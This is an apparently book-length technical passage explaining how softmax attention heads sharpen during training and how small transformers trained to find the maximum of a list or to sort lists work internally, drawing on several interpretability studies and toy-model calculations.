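The gradient also vanishes if nearly all the attention is on a wrong token. In the same example, a head that starts with the wrong token 6.9 ahead needs 506 units of time just to make the scores equal. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) therefore assumes small initial weights in its proofs. The query matrix's gradient vanishes too, because the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query contains the factor $\mathrm{diag}(w) - ww^{\top}$. *Echo* (2026) shows that saturated attention suppresses the query's gradient through this factor.

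Soft attention becomes hard attention as the scale $\beta$ grows without limit. For two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the slope $\beta w_{\text{top}}(1-w_{\text{top}})$ is 0.197 at a scale of 1, 0.033 at a scale of 5 and 0.00000004 at a scale of 20. At an exact tie the slope is $\beta/4$, which keeps growing with the scale. Hard attention weights therefore jump at ties and are flat everywhere else, so the gradient doesn't show which score to change. A head can instead learn with soft weights and become almost hard as its scores grow.

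### The direction in which the weights grow

If attending to a single token gives the lowest loss, larger weights can always reduce the loss a little more, because softmax never removes the leak completely. The weights have no finite best value, but their direction can settle. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied this direction in a model with yes/no labels, a fixed readout and a single trainable query vector $p$. Each token has a payoff, which measures how well the model would do with all its attention on that token. (They call it a "token score", but it isn't the attention score.) For the token with the highest payoff in each training list, consider the problem

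$$\min \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot (k_{\text{top}} - k_t) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every other token } t \text{ in every list.}$$

The solution points in the same direction as the fixed-length vector that maximizes the smallest gap, so it is called the maximum-margin solution. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, separate two classes of data in the same way.

Tarzanagh and colleagues prove, under restrictive conditions, that $p$ grows without limit and its direction converges to such a solution. The loss must be smooth and always fall as the prediction improves. If all the other tokens in a list have equal payoffs, $p$ grows without limit from any starting point, but they prove that it reaches the best direction only when there is a single training list. With many lists and arbitrary payoffs, $p$ must start long enough and close enough to a solution. The selected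 tokens then only have to beat their closest competitors, so gradient descent can settle on a token that isn't the best in its list.

These theorems don't cover a model with many possible answers, but we can solve the same problem for a max-finding head. Suppose the query is always 1 and each number from 0 to 9 has its own key. The shortest vector of keys that scores each number at least 1 above every smaller number is −4.5, −3.5, …, 4.5. Multiplying these keys by 5 gives the keys of the hand-built head, shifted to centre on zero. Only neighbouring numbers are exactly 1 apart, so the solution depends only on the hard examples, the lists in which the runner-up is one below the maximum. If 8 and 9 never appeared together in training, the solution would give them equal keys.

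Later work extended the theory in several directions:

- **Separate matrices.** Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, showed that the measure of size changes if training adjusts the query and key matrices separately. The solution then minimises the nuclear norm of their product, the sum of its singular values, instead of the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm). They proved this for models with a gradually relaxed limit on weight size. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, proved it for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, assuming that the direction converges and that the matrices are diagonal or suitably aligned with the data.
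- **Global convergence and speed.** Vasudeva and colleagues proved convergence from any initial direction if the tokens' vectors are nearly at right angles. They divide each gradient by its length, which stops the steps from shrinking, so the weights grow in proportion to $t$ and the leak falls exponentially. The error in the direction falls like $t^{-3/4}$. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) covers a wider family of algorithms, but its guaranteed rate is only a power of $1/\log t$.
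- **Squared error.** Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, proved a similar result for an induction head. The smallest gap grows like $\frac12 \ln t$, half as fast as in the two-token example, because squaring the error adds another factor of the leak to the gradient. Their theorem applies only if the loss reaches zero and further technical conditions hold. In some runs, the cosine similarity between the weights and the predicted direction only reached 0.8 to 0.95.

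The nuclear norm favours low-rank matrices, which may help explain why the QK tables of Gross and colleagues are so close to rank one. A list that ends in 7 has a maximum of at least 7, so the table's row for that query doesn't need to rank the numbers below 7. For the numbers 0 to 2 with one-hot embeddings, the table with the smallest Frobenius norm omits this unnecessary ranking, so its rows differ. Its nuclear norm is 2.51, compared with 2.45 for a table with three identical rows (−1, 0, 1).

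### Sharp attention that the task doesn't require

A max-finding head has to be sharp, but training can also produce sharp attention when an even average would work. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, explain this with a model in which a list of scores and a matrix of value vectors are trained together. The more attention a token has, the faster its value vector grows in the useful direction. By the gradient formula, its score rises if its value is more useful than the weighted average, so a small initial lead reinforces itself.

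With the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, they prove that the weights converge to a one-hot vector. All the weight goes to the token whose value vector is the most useful at the start, even though many other combinations of weights and values would give the same output. Convergence can be slow. Their bound on the ratio of another token's weight to that token's weight falls only as $1/\log t$. With squared error, the gradient approaches zero sooner and the weights generally don't become one-hot. The effect requires training the scores and values together. It didn't appear when they replaced softmax with separate sigmoid or ReLU functions, which don't compare each token with an average.

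The proofs assume that the gradient points along one fixed target direction, which may not be true in a transformer. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, and found that attention was much sharper in the softmax model. In a classification task where any single token was enough to determine the answer, they could easily reverse a one-head softmax model's prediction by changing one token, so sharp attention is weak evidence that a task needs it.

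### How weight size limits the score spread

The score spread is the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores in a list. Veličković and colleagues derive a limit on it from the sizes of the weights and inputs. A matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma$, is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If $y$ is the vector that supplies the query,

$$|s_j| = |(W_Q y)\cdot(W_K x_j)| \le \|W_Q y\|\,\|W_K x_j\| \le \sigma_Q \sigma_K \|y\|\,\|x_j\|.$$

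The scores can lie on either side of zero, so

$$s_{\max} - s_{\min} \le 2\,\sigma_Q\sigma_K \|y\| \max_j \|x_j\|.$$

The limit can be much larger than the actual spread. For the hand-built head with centred keys, $\sigma_Q$ is 3.16, $\sigma_K$ is 45.4 and the one-hot inputs have length 1, so the limit is 287, while the actual spread is 45.

If normalisation fixes the lengths of the inputs, only the query and key matrices can raise the limit on the spread of the scores. Suppose a head ranks 64 numbers with a scaled step of 5, using inputs of length $\sqrt{32}$ and a score scale of $1/\sqrt{32}$. The scaled spread is $63 \times 5 = 315$, so $\sigma_Q\sigma_K$ has to be at least 28.

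Veličković and colleagues tracked the spread and its limit while they trained a single-head model to report the class of the highest-priority item in a list. Across ten random seeds, the spread grew during training and stayed below the limit. The limit also grew, even though the loss penalized large weights.

Spreads in language models can be much smaller than 315. On about 4,000 tokens of code, the average spread was 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.74. Over 4,000 tokens, a head with a spread of 5.69 would give at least 93 per cent of its attention to tokens other than the top one, even if they all had the lowest score. Vanishing gradients and noise in the training labels are possible reasons for the small spreads.

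### What determines the final gap

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gives the gap a finite best value. Consider a head with a one-entry query $q$, where the top token's key is $k$ ahead of all the others, so the gap is $g = qk$. Let the loss be the leak plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}(q^2 + k^2)$. For a given gap, the penalty is smallest when $q = k$, and it then equals $\lambda g$. The total is lowest when

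$$\text{leak}\,(1 - \text{leak}) = \lambda,$$

so for small $\lambda$ the leak settles near $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and two tokens, the gap is 6.9, and making $\lambda$ ten times smaller adds only 2.3.

Longer training lists raise the final gap, in this example to 8.3 for five tokens and 9.6 for sixteen. Veličković and colleagues trained their model on a mixture of lengths from 5 to 16 to prepare it for longer lists. They also used weight decay, because large weights make the model more likely to overfit and to give a wrong item the highest score.

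Rare hard examples have less influence because the average loss weights each type of list by how often it appears. If a type makes up a fraction $f$ of the training data, its leak is multiplied by $f$ in the average loss, and the leak settles near $\lambda/f$ if nothing else affects that gap. Of the 16,777,216 lists in the max-of-4 task, 47,630 have 63 and 62 as their two largest distinct values, but only 14 have 1 and 0. Weight decay can therefore keep the step between 0 and 1 small, even though the maximum-margin solution makes all the steps equal.

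The effect of label noise depends on the loss. Suppose 1 per cent of the labels name the wrong one of two tokens. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the labelled token's attention weight, it is lowest when the leak is 1 per cent, which limits the score gap to 4.6. If the loss is the leak itself, the noise shrinks the gradient by only 2 per cent, and the gap keeps growing. In a complete model, the OV circuit can also stay small enough to keep the output probabilities below 1, so the attention can still sharpen.

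The OV circuit also competes with the QK circuit, because it can reduce the loss without sharper attention. For the input 9, 8, 7, 7, enlarging the OV circuit made the correct answer almost certain without sharpening the attention. Once the loss is close to zero, little gradient remains to widen the gap. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, analysed this competition in a simplified one-layer model. Until attention saturates, the OV circuit grows like $\log t$ and the QK circuit grows like $(\log t)^2$ times the ratio of their learning rates. In their simulations, the loss went to zero at every ratio. The attention on relevant tokens came close to 1 when the QK circuit learned 100 times as fast as the OV circuit, but attention stayed nearly uniform when the QK circuit learned 100 times as slowly.

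They then raised only the learning rate of the query and key matrices in models trained on three language tasks:

| Task | Increase in learning rate | Test score, before → after | Examples with most attention on relevant tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 20 times | 56.1 → 56.9 | 12.7% → 43.0% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 100 times | 92.4 → 93.4 | 41.7% → 76.9% |
| Hate speech detection | 30 times | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 43.5% |

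Attention became much sharper while the test scores barely changed. On some lists, a larger OV circuit can't make up for blunt attention. For the list 9, 8, 8, 2 at a scale of 0.5, the two 8s together get more attention than the 9, so enlarging the OV circuit beyond a certain size increases the loss. Lists like this continue to produce a gradient that widens the score gap.

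## Inspecting a transformer trained to find the maximum

We can tell from a trained head's weights how sharp it has become and whether it works like the hand-built one. Gross and colleagues examined the weights of 151 max-of-4 models, trained the same way from different random seeds. Each model has a single head, 64 token embeddings and a learned position vector for each of the four places in the list. Training takes 3,000 steps on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5 per cent of all possible lists, and finishes in under an hour on one processor.

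On average, the models answer 99.92 per cent of all 16,777,216 lists correctly, which leaves about 13,400 errors per model. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.15 percentage points, nearly twice the average error rate of 0.08 per cent. Since error rates can't be negative, a few poor models must account for much of the total error.

### Splitting the model into five tables

The first step is to multiply out the matrices, keeping the effects of tokens and positions apart. The vector at position $j$ is the sum of a token embedding $e_{t_j}$ and a position vector $p_j$. Gross and colleagues move the average position vector $\bar p$ into the token part:

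$$x_j = (e_{t_j} + \bar p) + (p_j - \bar p).$$

The first bracket depends only on the token and the second only on its position. The query always comes from the fourth place, so its vector is $e_q + p_4$ for a last token $q$. Each attention score is then the sum of a token score and a position score:

$$s_j = \underbrace{(e_q + p_4)^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, (e_{t_j} + \bar p)}_{\text{token score}} + \underbrace{(e_q + p_4)^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, (p_j - \bar p)}_{\text{position score}}.$$

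The OV circuit splits in the same way. The direct path needs only one table, because it always starts from the last position.

| Table | Size | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | 64 × 64 | Score of a key token for a given last token |
| Position scores | 64 × 4 | What a key's position adds to that score |
| Token outputs | 64 × 64 | What full attention to a token adds to an output logit |
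| Position outputs | 4 × 64 | What full attention to a position adds to an output logit |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | What the last token adds to an output logit without the head |

Together the five tables have 12,800 entries, more than the model's 8,320 parameters, but each entry has a direct meaning. This step is exact apart from rounding, so the tables are enough to calculate the model's output logits for every list.

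### Testing whether scores rise with value

A heat map of the token scores changes steadily from left to right, as the key token gets larger, and much less from top to bottom, as the last token changes. To measure how well the table fits this pattern, Gross and colleagues computed its singular value decomposition. This writes a table $A$ as a sum of rank-one tables of decreasing size:

$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

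Each $u$ has one entry per query token and each $v$ has one per key token. These vectors all have length 1, so each component's size is its singular value $\sigma$.

The first singular value is about 7,800 on average and the second is 13, so a single component describes nearly the whole table. The component's query side is almost constant, with entries of about 0.1243, where 64 equal entries would each be 0.125. Its key side increases with each key token from 0 to 63. After division by $\sqrt{32}$, the score increases by 1.236 on average when the key token increases by one. A token therefore gets about $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ times the attention of the token just below it.

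These figures are consistent with each other. Evenly spaced scores with this slope, repeated in 64 identical rows, would give a singular value of about 8,270 if they were centred on zero and about 16,300 if they started at zero. So the trained keys appear to be roughly centred, like those of the maximum-margin solution.

The query isn't constant, however. The squares of its 64 entries must add up to 1, so an average entry of 0.1243 implies that the entries vary by roughly 10 per cent. This variation appears in the heat map as light and dark bands, because some last tokens separate the scores more than others.

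If the second component were spread evenly over the table, it would change each scaled score by only about 0.04. But if it were concentrated in a few entries, it could change the gap between two keys by up to $13\sqrt2/\sqrt{32} \approx 3.3$, which is more than two steps. The singular values alone therefore don't prove that every larger token gets a higher score.

### Checking the copying

If the head copies the token it attends to, each row of the token-output table should have its largest entry on the diagonal, which holds the output logit of the attended token. In the models of Gross and colleagues, the diagonal entry is 21.68 above the other entries on average. It is the largest in its row for all tokens above about 6.6, with some variation between models.

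For smaller tokens, the model can give the wrong answer even when it attends fully to the right number. This lowers accuracy only slightly, since only 7⁴ = 2,401 lists, or 0.014 per cent, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. A training run includes about 55 of them among its 384,000 lists, so the model gets little training in copying these numbers correctly.

Copying can't be perfectly even for the larger tokens either. Every vector has only 32 entries, so the token-output table has rank at most 32. Perfectly even copying would make the off-diagonal entries equal within each row and the diagonal a fixed amount higher, and such a table has rank at least 63. To estimate how uneven the copying must be, we can use the fact that for any table of rank $r$, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most $r$ times the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting each row's off-diagonal average raises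 the rank to at most 33. If every diagonal entry is 21.68 above its row's average, the off-diagonal entries must have a standard deviation of at least 2.6 around their row averages.

### Removing the position scores

The position scores have an average size of 0.31 after scaling, compared with a step of 1.236 between neighbouring tokens. To test whether they matter, Gross and colleagues set them all to zero (zero ablation). The four position scores for a given query always add up to zero, so this is the same as replacing each one with their average. Mean accuracy rose from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, a change much smaller than the variation between seeds. The position outputs are also negligible.

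The direct path is larger, with entries of about 2.54 in absolute size, which is less than an eighth of the average copying margin. Gross and colleagues put the fraction at about a twentieth in the model they examined most closely. Most of the direct path is a bias towards larger numbers that hardly depends on the last token. This bias helps because the maximum of four random numbers is usually large. A weak diagonal pattern also favours the last token as the answer.

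### The list 62, 62, 62, 63

To see how much room these models have for error, we can put the averages into an idealised calculation. Assume that every step between neighbouring tokens is 1.236, that every diagonal output entry is exactly 21.68 above the rest of its row, and that the position scores and the direct path are zero. The 63 then has 3.44 times the attention of each 62, and its share is

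$$w_{63} = \frac{3.44}{3.44 + 3} \approx 0.534.$$

The three 62s share the other 46.6 per cent. The output logit for 63 is ahead by $(0.534 - 0.466) \times 21.68 \approx 1.5$, so the model is right, but only just. With fewer copies of the runner-up it has far more room:

| List | Attention on 63 | Attention on 62 | Lead of 63 in output logits | Lists of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 62, 63 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 11.9 | 976,500 |
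| 0, 62, 62, 63 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 5.7 | 23,436 |
| 62, 62, 62, 63 | 53.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 | 252 |

The last column counts the lists in which the maximum, whatever its value, appears once, the number just below it appears one, two or three times, and all the other numbers are smaller still.

Any of the small effects could reverse a lead of 1.5. The direct path changes the lead by the difference between its entries for 62 and 63, and single entries are typically 2.54 in size. Its bias towards larger numbers helps the 63, while its bias towards the last token helps whichever number comes last. The unavoidable scatter in the copying is of a similar size. In the attention, the lead disappears once the step falls to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, the limit for three copies of the runner-up. That is 11 per cent below the average step, and the query varies by about that much from one last token to another.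 The lead would also disappear if the position scores favoured the 62s by 0.14.

A particular trained model may have a larger margin than this, because the slope of 1.236 is an average over the whole vocabulary, and the step from 62 to 63 can be larger. Running the model on the four orderings of the list shows whether it gets that list right.

The zero ablation can't settle the question, because a model could fail on all 252 lists of this kind without a visible change in its accuracy.

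### Averages and exhaustive checks

The accuracy of 99.92 per cent comes from running every model on every list. The diagonal check covers every token, but it assumes full attention to that token. The other figures (1.236 for the slope, 21.68 for the copying margin, 0.31 for the position scores and 2.54 for the direct path) are averages over table entries and models, so they don't describe the worst list.

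Based on the averages, a model should make no errors, since the step of 1.236 is above $\ln 3$. The average model's roughly 13,400 errors must therefore come from departures from the averages, such as uneven steps, uneven copying and the direct path. Poor copying of the smallest numbers can explain only some of these errors, because even failing on all 2,401 lists of numbers from 0 to 6 would account for less than a fifth of them.

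Anyone inspecting such a model can check the extremes as well as the averages. The token-score table has 64 × 63 = 4,032 differences between neighbouring keys, and the smallest shows whether any last token disturbs the ranking. The smallest lead of each diagonal entry over the rest of its row shows which numbers the head copies badly. Turning these minima into an accuracy bound for the whole model requires a proof.

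### The same mechanism in longer lists

Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer lists. They estimated the accuracy by sampling:

| Numbers in the list | Vocabulary | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 99.90% |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88% |
| 10 | 128 | 99.72% |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% |

High accuracy is even weaker evidence of sharpness here. Lists with nineteen copies of the number just below the maximum require a step of $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, but they make up only 1,260 of the roughly 10³⁶ lists of twenty numbers.

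Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tested quantitatively whether the tables account for a model's performance. Wu's model has the same architecture and finds the largest of ten different numbers from a vocabulary of 64. Wu measured performance by soft accuracy, the average probability the model gives to the correct answer.

Wu's method estimates this probability from the tables, without running the model, separately for each possible maximum. For a fixed maximum and last token, it first works out the score distributions of the maximum and of a randomly chosen other token. It then treats the other nine tokens as independent to estimate the attention weights. After averaging over the last token, it does the same for the output logits. It stores each distribution as the averages of ten equally likely groups.

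The estimate was 0.99992, and the measured soft accuracy was 0.99990. Accuracy is easy to estimate for a nearly perfect model, so Wu also repeated the comparison on 100 copies with random noise added to every parameter. The estimates were still informative, but they were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more groups consistently lowered the estimates. The method also leaves out the hardest case for a max-finding head, in which the second-largest number is repeated, because it only considers lists of different numbers.

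### Other trained models and the Bau Lab puzzle

Finding the maximum of a list is a beginner problem in interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's collection of 200 open problems, and several people have since worked on it. The tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* uses it to introduce the QK and OV circuits.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers*, Thaker trained a one-head model with 64 tokens and vectors of 32 entries on lists of two or three numbers. It reached only about 96 per cent accuracy on lists held back from training. Most mistakes were on close numbers, such as answering 53 for the list 53, 54. In one failure, the head split its attention between the two tokens. A model trained on lists of one to ten numbers reached 99.92 per cent.

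Thaker's explanation is that holding out short lists can remove a pair such as 44 and 45 from training, whereas with longer lists the two numbers still appear together in the training data. This is consistent with the maximum-margin solution, which gives equal keys to a pair removed in this way.

In April 2026 Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, challenged the public to work out the algorithms of two similar models. The challenge, *Max of List* (2026), uses attention-only transformers, both trained to 100 per cent accuracy. The easier one has a single layer and a token for each number from 0 to 9. The harder one has two layers and handles numbers from 0 to 99, each split into a tens token and a ones token. The challenge is part of Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series that comes with trained weights and training code. Submissions closed on 30 April, and the puzzle's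 page gives no official solution.

One published analysis of the easier model, *How to read Head 3's OV matrix after finding max-selective attention*, gets about halfway. The model has four heads and vectors of 64 entries, and it reads five digits before a marker that asks for the answer. The analysis measured the attention from this marker on a sample of 10,000 lists:

| Head | Most-attended digit is a maximum | Attention on maximum digits | Attention on special tokens |
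|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.1% | 17.5% | 82.4% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 43.9% | 55.7% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 0.2% |

Head 3 clearly selects the maximum. With only 100,000 possible lists of five digits, a complete check would be easy.

Copying has yet to be tested. The test proposed in the analysis is to multiply the ten digit embeddings through head 3's OV circuit and look for a strong diagonal, first without position vectors and then with each of the five. Perfectly even copying is possible because the head's value vectors have 16 entries and there are only ten digits. A strong diagonal wouldn't show that head 3 produces the answer alone, since head 2 also gives 44 per cent of its attention to maximum digits. Removing each head in turn would test that.

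The two-digit model has to combine digits before it can compare numbers. Thaker's experiments suggest why a second layer helps. A small model that compared two five-digit numbers, one digit per token, stayed at about 60 per cent accuracy. It often mixed digits from the two numbers. Given 80828 and 31326, for example, it answered 81826, which takes each digit from the same position in one of the inputs. Adding a second layer and a second head raised accuracy to almost 100 per cent, but Thaker added them together, so the result doesn't show which of them the model needed.

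## Sorting a list one token at a time

A model can sort a list by writing its numbers one at a time, from smallest to largest, after reading the unsorted list and a separator token, SEP. For the list 5, 2, 9, 7, the finished sequence is 5, 2, 9, 7, SEP, 2, 5, 7, 9. The correct output at the separator is the smallest number, and at each written number it is the next larger number in the list. If the list has no repeats, the last written number is enough to determine how far the sort has progressed.

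### Attending to the next larger number

The head has to find the smallest of the numbers that are larger than the last one. This is a filtered minimum, so we can reuse the additive match term and reverse the sign of the value. For a last token $q$ and a key $k$ from 0 to 9, let

$$s(q,k) = 20\,[k > q] - k,$$

where the bracket is 1 if $k$ is larger than $q$ and 0 otherwise. As a query, the separator counts as smaller than every number, and as a key it always scores 0. An OV circuit that copies the attended token completes the design. At a scale of 1, it sorts 5, 2, 9, 7 in four steps:

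| Last token | Scores of the larger numbers | Attention on the next number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 18 for 2, 15 for 5, 13 for 7, 11 for 9 | 94.6% | 2 |
| 2 | 15 for 5, 13 for 7, 11 for 9 | 86.7% | 5 |
| 5 | 13 for 7, 11 for 9 | 88.1% | 7 |
| 7 | 11 for 9 | 99.998% | 9 |

The head can still attend to the numbers already written, but none of them is larger than the last one, so they all score 0 or less and get almost no attention.

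The QK circuit has to treat keys larger than the last number written differently from smaller ones. If the model simply attended to the number nearest to the last one, it would fail on the list 3, 4, 9, because after writing 4 it would go back to 3 instead of moving on to 9. Shifting the target upwards, so that the score falls equally in both directions with distance from $q + t$, doesn't work either. For the list 0, 9, the 9 must outscore the 0 that the model has just written, which requires $t > 4.5$. For the list 0, 1, 2, the 1 must outscore the 2 after the model has written 0, which requires $t < 1.5$, and no $t$ satisfies both conditions.

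This makes the QK table more complicated than one that ranks tokens by value, which needs only rank one. The table for the scores above has rank 10, the maximum for ten number keys, because the cut-off between larger and smaller numbers changes with every query. A trained head only has to get the order of the scores right, so it can use a lower-rank approximation.

### What trained heads attend to

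*One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (Bagiński and Kolly, 2023) describes the asymmetric pattern in a one-layer model that sorts fixed-length lists without repeats. The model attends to numbers larger than the current one, and more strongly to those closer in value. The pattern was clearest with a single head, and models with more heads learned more complex algorithms.

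Qi and Zhong, who studied tiny sorting models at a machine learning bootcamp in January 2023, found the same mechanism in a one-head model that sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 14. There are only 3,003 possible sorted lists, and the model got all of them right. Oddly, its QK table gives the last written number more attention than a number 6 above it, although the higher number can be the correct next one. The higher number comes next only in lists such as 0, 6, 7, …, 14, on which the model had its highest loss. Qi and Zhong suspect that the model gets these lists right because it saw all of them in training.

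In October 2023 Callum McDougall set a two-head sorting model as a public challenge for ARENA, an AI safety training programme. Its heads also attend to larger numbers, but often not to the right one. If three numbers $x < y < z$ are close together, the last token $x$ may attend more to $z$ than to $y$, but the model still outputs $y$. The OV circuit corrects the error because attention to a number also raises the output logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

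Suppose, for example, that full attention to a number adds 10 to its own output logit, 3 to that of the neighbour below and −3 to that of the neighbour above. With 45 per cent of the attention on $y$ and 55 per cent on $z$, the output logits are

$$y:\ 0.45 \times 10 + 0.55 \times 3 = 6.15, \qquad z:\ 0.55 \times 10 - 0.45 \times 3 = 4.15.$$

The model picks the smaller number until $z$ gets 13/7 (about 1.9) times as much attention as $y$. An attention map alone can therefore make such a model look worse than it is. The challenge model does fail on lists with large jumps between neighbouring numbers, which are rare in random training lists.

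### How two heads divide the work

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) follows a model like McDougall's through training. The model sorts lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, and its vocabulary has 52 tokens, one for each possible number and one for the separator. It has one layer and two heads with 48-entry queries and keys.

The model can sort within a few hundred training steps, and at that point its two heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. The heads then divide the numbers into separate blocks. Urdshals and Urdshals call this division vocabulary splitting. Each head's OV table has a positive diagonal only in its own blocks. In the challenge model, one head copies roughly the numbers 28 to 37, and the other copies most of the rest.

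The local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity, is lower when the weights have more room to change without raising the loss. It fell as the heads divided the numbers among themselves, so the split is the simpler arrangement by this measure. The split also appeared without weight decay, though less cleanly.

Splitting also allows steeper scores. The attention score has to fall as the key gets larger within a block, and a shorter block leaves room for a larger fall per number relative to the size of the table's entries. The steepness needed depends on the spacing of the training lists, meaning the difference between neighbouring numbers after sorting. For ten random numbers from 0 to 50, the mean spacing is about 4.7. Urdshals and Urdshals varied the mean spacing more than fivefold by training on longer lists, shorter lists and larger vocabularies, and the slope of the scores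 times the mean spacing stayed at about 0.5. If the numbers are half as far apart, the scores fall about twice as steeply, which keeps the score gap between typical neighbours the same. We would expect this if training stops widening the gap once the loss is small, although they didn't test the explanation by changing the slopes directly.

The scores are much less reliable for large jumps. In the parts of the QK tables that handle numbers close to the last one, the mean loss was between 0.02 and 0.04. In three parts that handle distant numbers, each covering less than half a per cent of the training data, the mean loss was between 0.30 and 0.62. In one of these three, the scores rose with the size of the key on average, so the wrong numbers tended to score higher.

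### When one head suppresses the other's copying

Urdshals and Urdshals also removed lists with large spacings until the mean spacing fell from 4.7 to 2.2. At first the heads split the numbers as before, but then the blocks of one head kept shrinking. Its OV diagonal eventually became negative for every number, while the other head copied the whole range. The head with the negative diagonal was performing copy suppression, which means lowering the output logits of the tokens it attends to. McDougall and others had previously found copy suppression in the language model GPT-2.

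The suppressing head has a small effect. Replacing its output with its average left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly. It also made the output probabilities more even, so the head normally makes the model more confident. In GPT-2, by contrast, copy suppression appears to reduce overconfidence. It isn't obvious how subtraction makes this model more confident. With purely diagonal OV tables, a suppressing head increases the right number's lead over a competitor only if it attends more to the competitor. The two heads' QK tables look similar, so off-diagonal entries or layer normalisation may also contribute.

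Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that lists with little variety in their spacing are easy enough for one head. Weight decay then shrinks the second head until it is too weak to dominate any block, but it can still make small corrections everywhere. With even more regular lists it is practically switched off. The variance of the spacing therefore matters as well as the mean, as a selection of their results shows:

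| Training lists | Mean spacing | Variance | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random numbers | 4.7 | 14.7 | Splitting |
| 10 numbers, wide lists removed | 2.7 | 3.9 | Splitting |
| 10 numbers, wide lists removed | 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy suppression |
| 10 numbers, wide lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One head switched off |
| 10 numbers, spacings from 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Splitting |
| 10 numbers, spacings from 2 to 19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | Copy suppression |
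| 10 numbers, spacings from 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | One head switched off |
| 23 random numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | One head switched off |

Reducing the mean from 4.7 to 2.2 also reduced the variance from 14.7 to 2.2, so that comparison doesn't separate their effects. Among the lists with a mean of about 5, the outcome changes with the variance alone. However, no single variance threshold fits the whole table, since 3.9 is enough for splitting at a mean of 2.7 but 10.5 isn't enough at a mean of 5.2. Other features of the lists must also matter, because one head switched off on the lists of 23 numbers even though their mean and variance are almost the same as those of the lists that produced copy suppression.

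Further training on the closely spaced lists turned a splitting model into a suppressing one, but further training on ordinary random lists didn't turn a suppressing model back into a splitting one.

### Adding a second layer

A second attention layer can help with closely spaced numbers. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models on lists of 16 different numbers. Each layer had one head and a feed-forward layer, and the models used no position vectors. All the models sorted random lists of this length perfectly. Removing the second attention layer changed nothing in some models, but in the others it reduced the share of correctly sorted lists to about zero.

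Models that use both attention layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while models that use only one failed. Longer lists have more closely spaced numbers, since the mean spacing of $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$ is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. In the extreme case, the numbers are consecutive integers, which has a probability of about $10^{-39}$ for a training list of 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 256. On such lists, models trained at this length predicted 89 per cent of the numbers correctly if they used one layer and made no errors if they used both. Training on lists of 64 numbers removed the one-layer models' weakness but reduced the largest jump between numbers that they could handle.

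At typical spacings, the first head attends most to the right number about 86 per cent of the time and the second about 99.5 per cent. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first head to attend to chosen numbers, the second head usually attended to a number between the last one written and the first head's target. The first head therefore seems to set an upper limit, so the second needs to rank only the numbers in a short window.

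The starting weights determine whether a model uses the second layer. With equal initial scales, 26 per cent of the models used both layers. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.010 to 0.013 increased this to 100 per cent, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. A second head in the same layer also helps, as one-layer models with two heads sorted the longer lists correctly. Removing either head destroyed most of their accuracy, which was not true of the model with a suppressing head.

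### Lists with repeats

The next-larger rule skips repeated numbers. For the list 5, 5, 7, it writes 5 and then 7. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that a single attention layer without position vectors can't sort lists with repeats, and a pair of examples proves it:

- 5, 5, 5, 7, SEP, 5, where the next number is 5
- 5, 5, 7, SEP, 5, 5, where the next number is 7

Both sequences contain four 5s, one 7 and a separator, and both end in 5. Without position vectors the attention head computes the same weighted average for both, so the model has to give the same answer.

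Two-layer models can learn to handle repeats. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained such models on lists of up to 20 numbers from 1 to 100. At the separator, the vector after the first attention layer points most strongly to the smallest number. At a number the model has already written, the vector after the second attention layer points to both that number and the next larger one. The last feed-forward layer then removes the current number if the larger one should come next.

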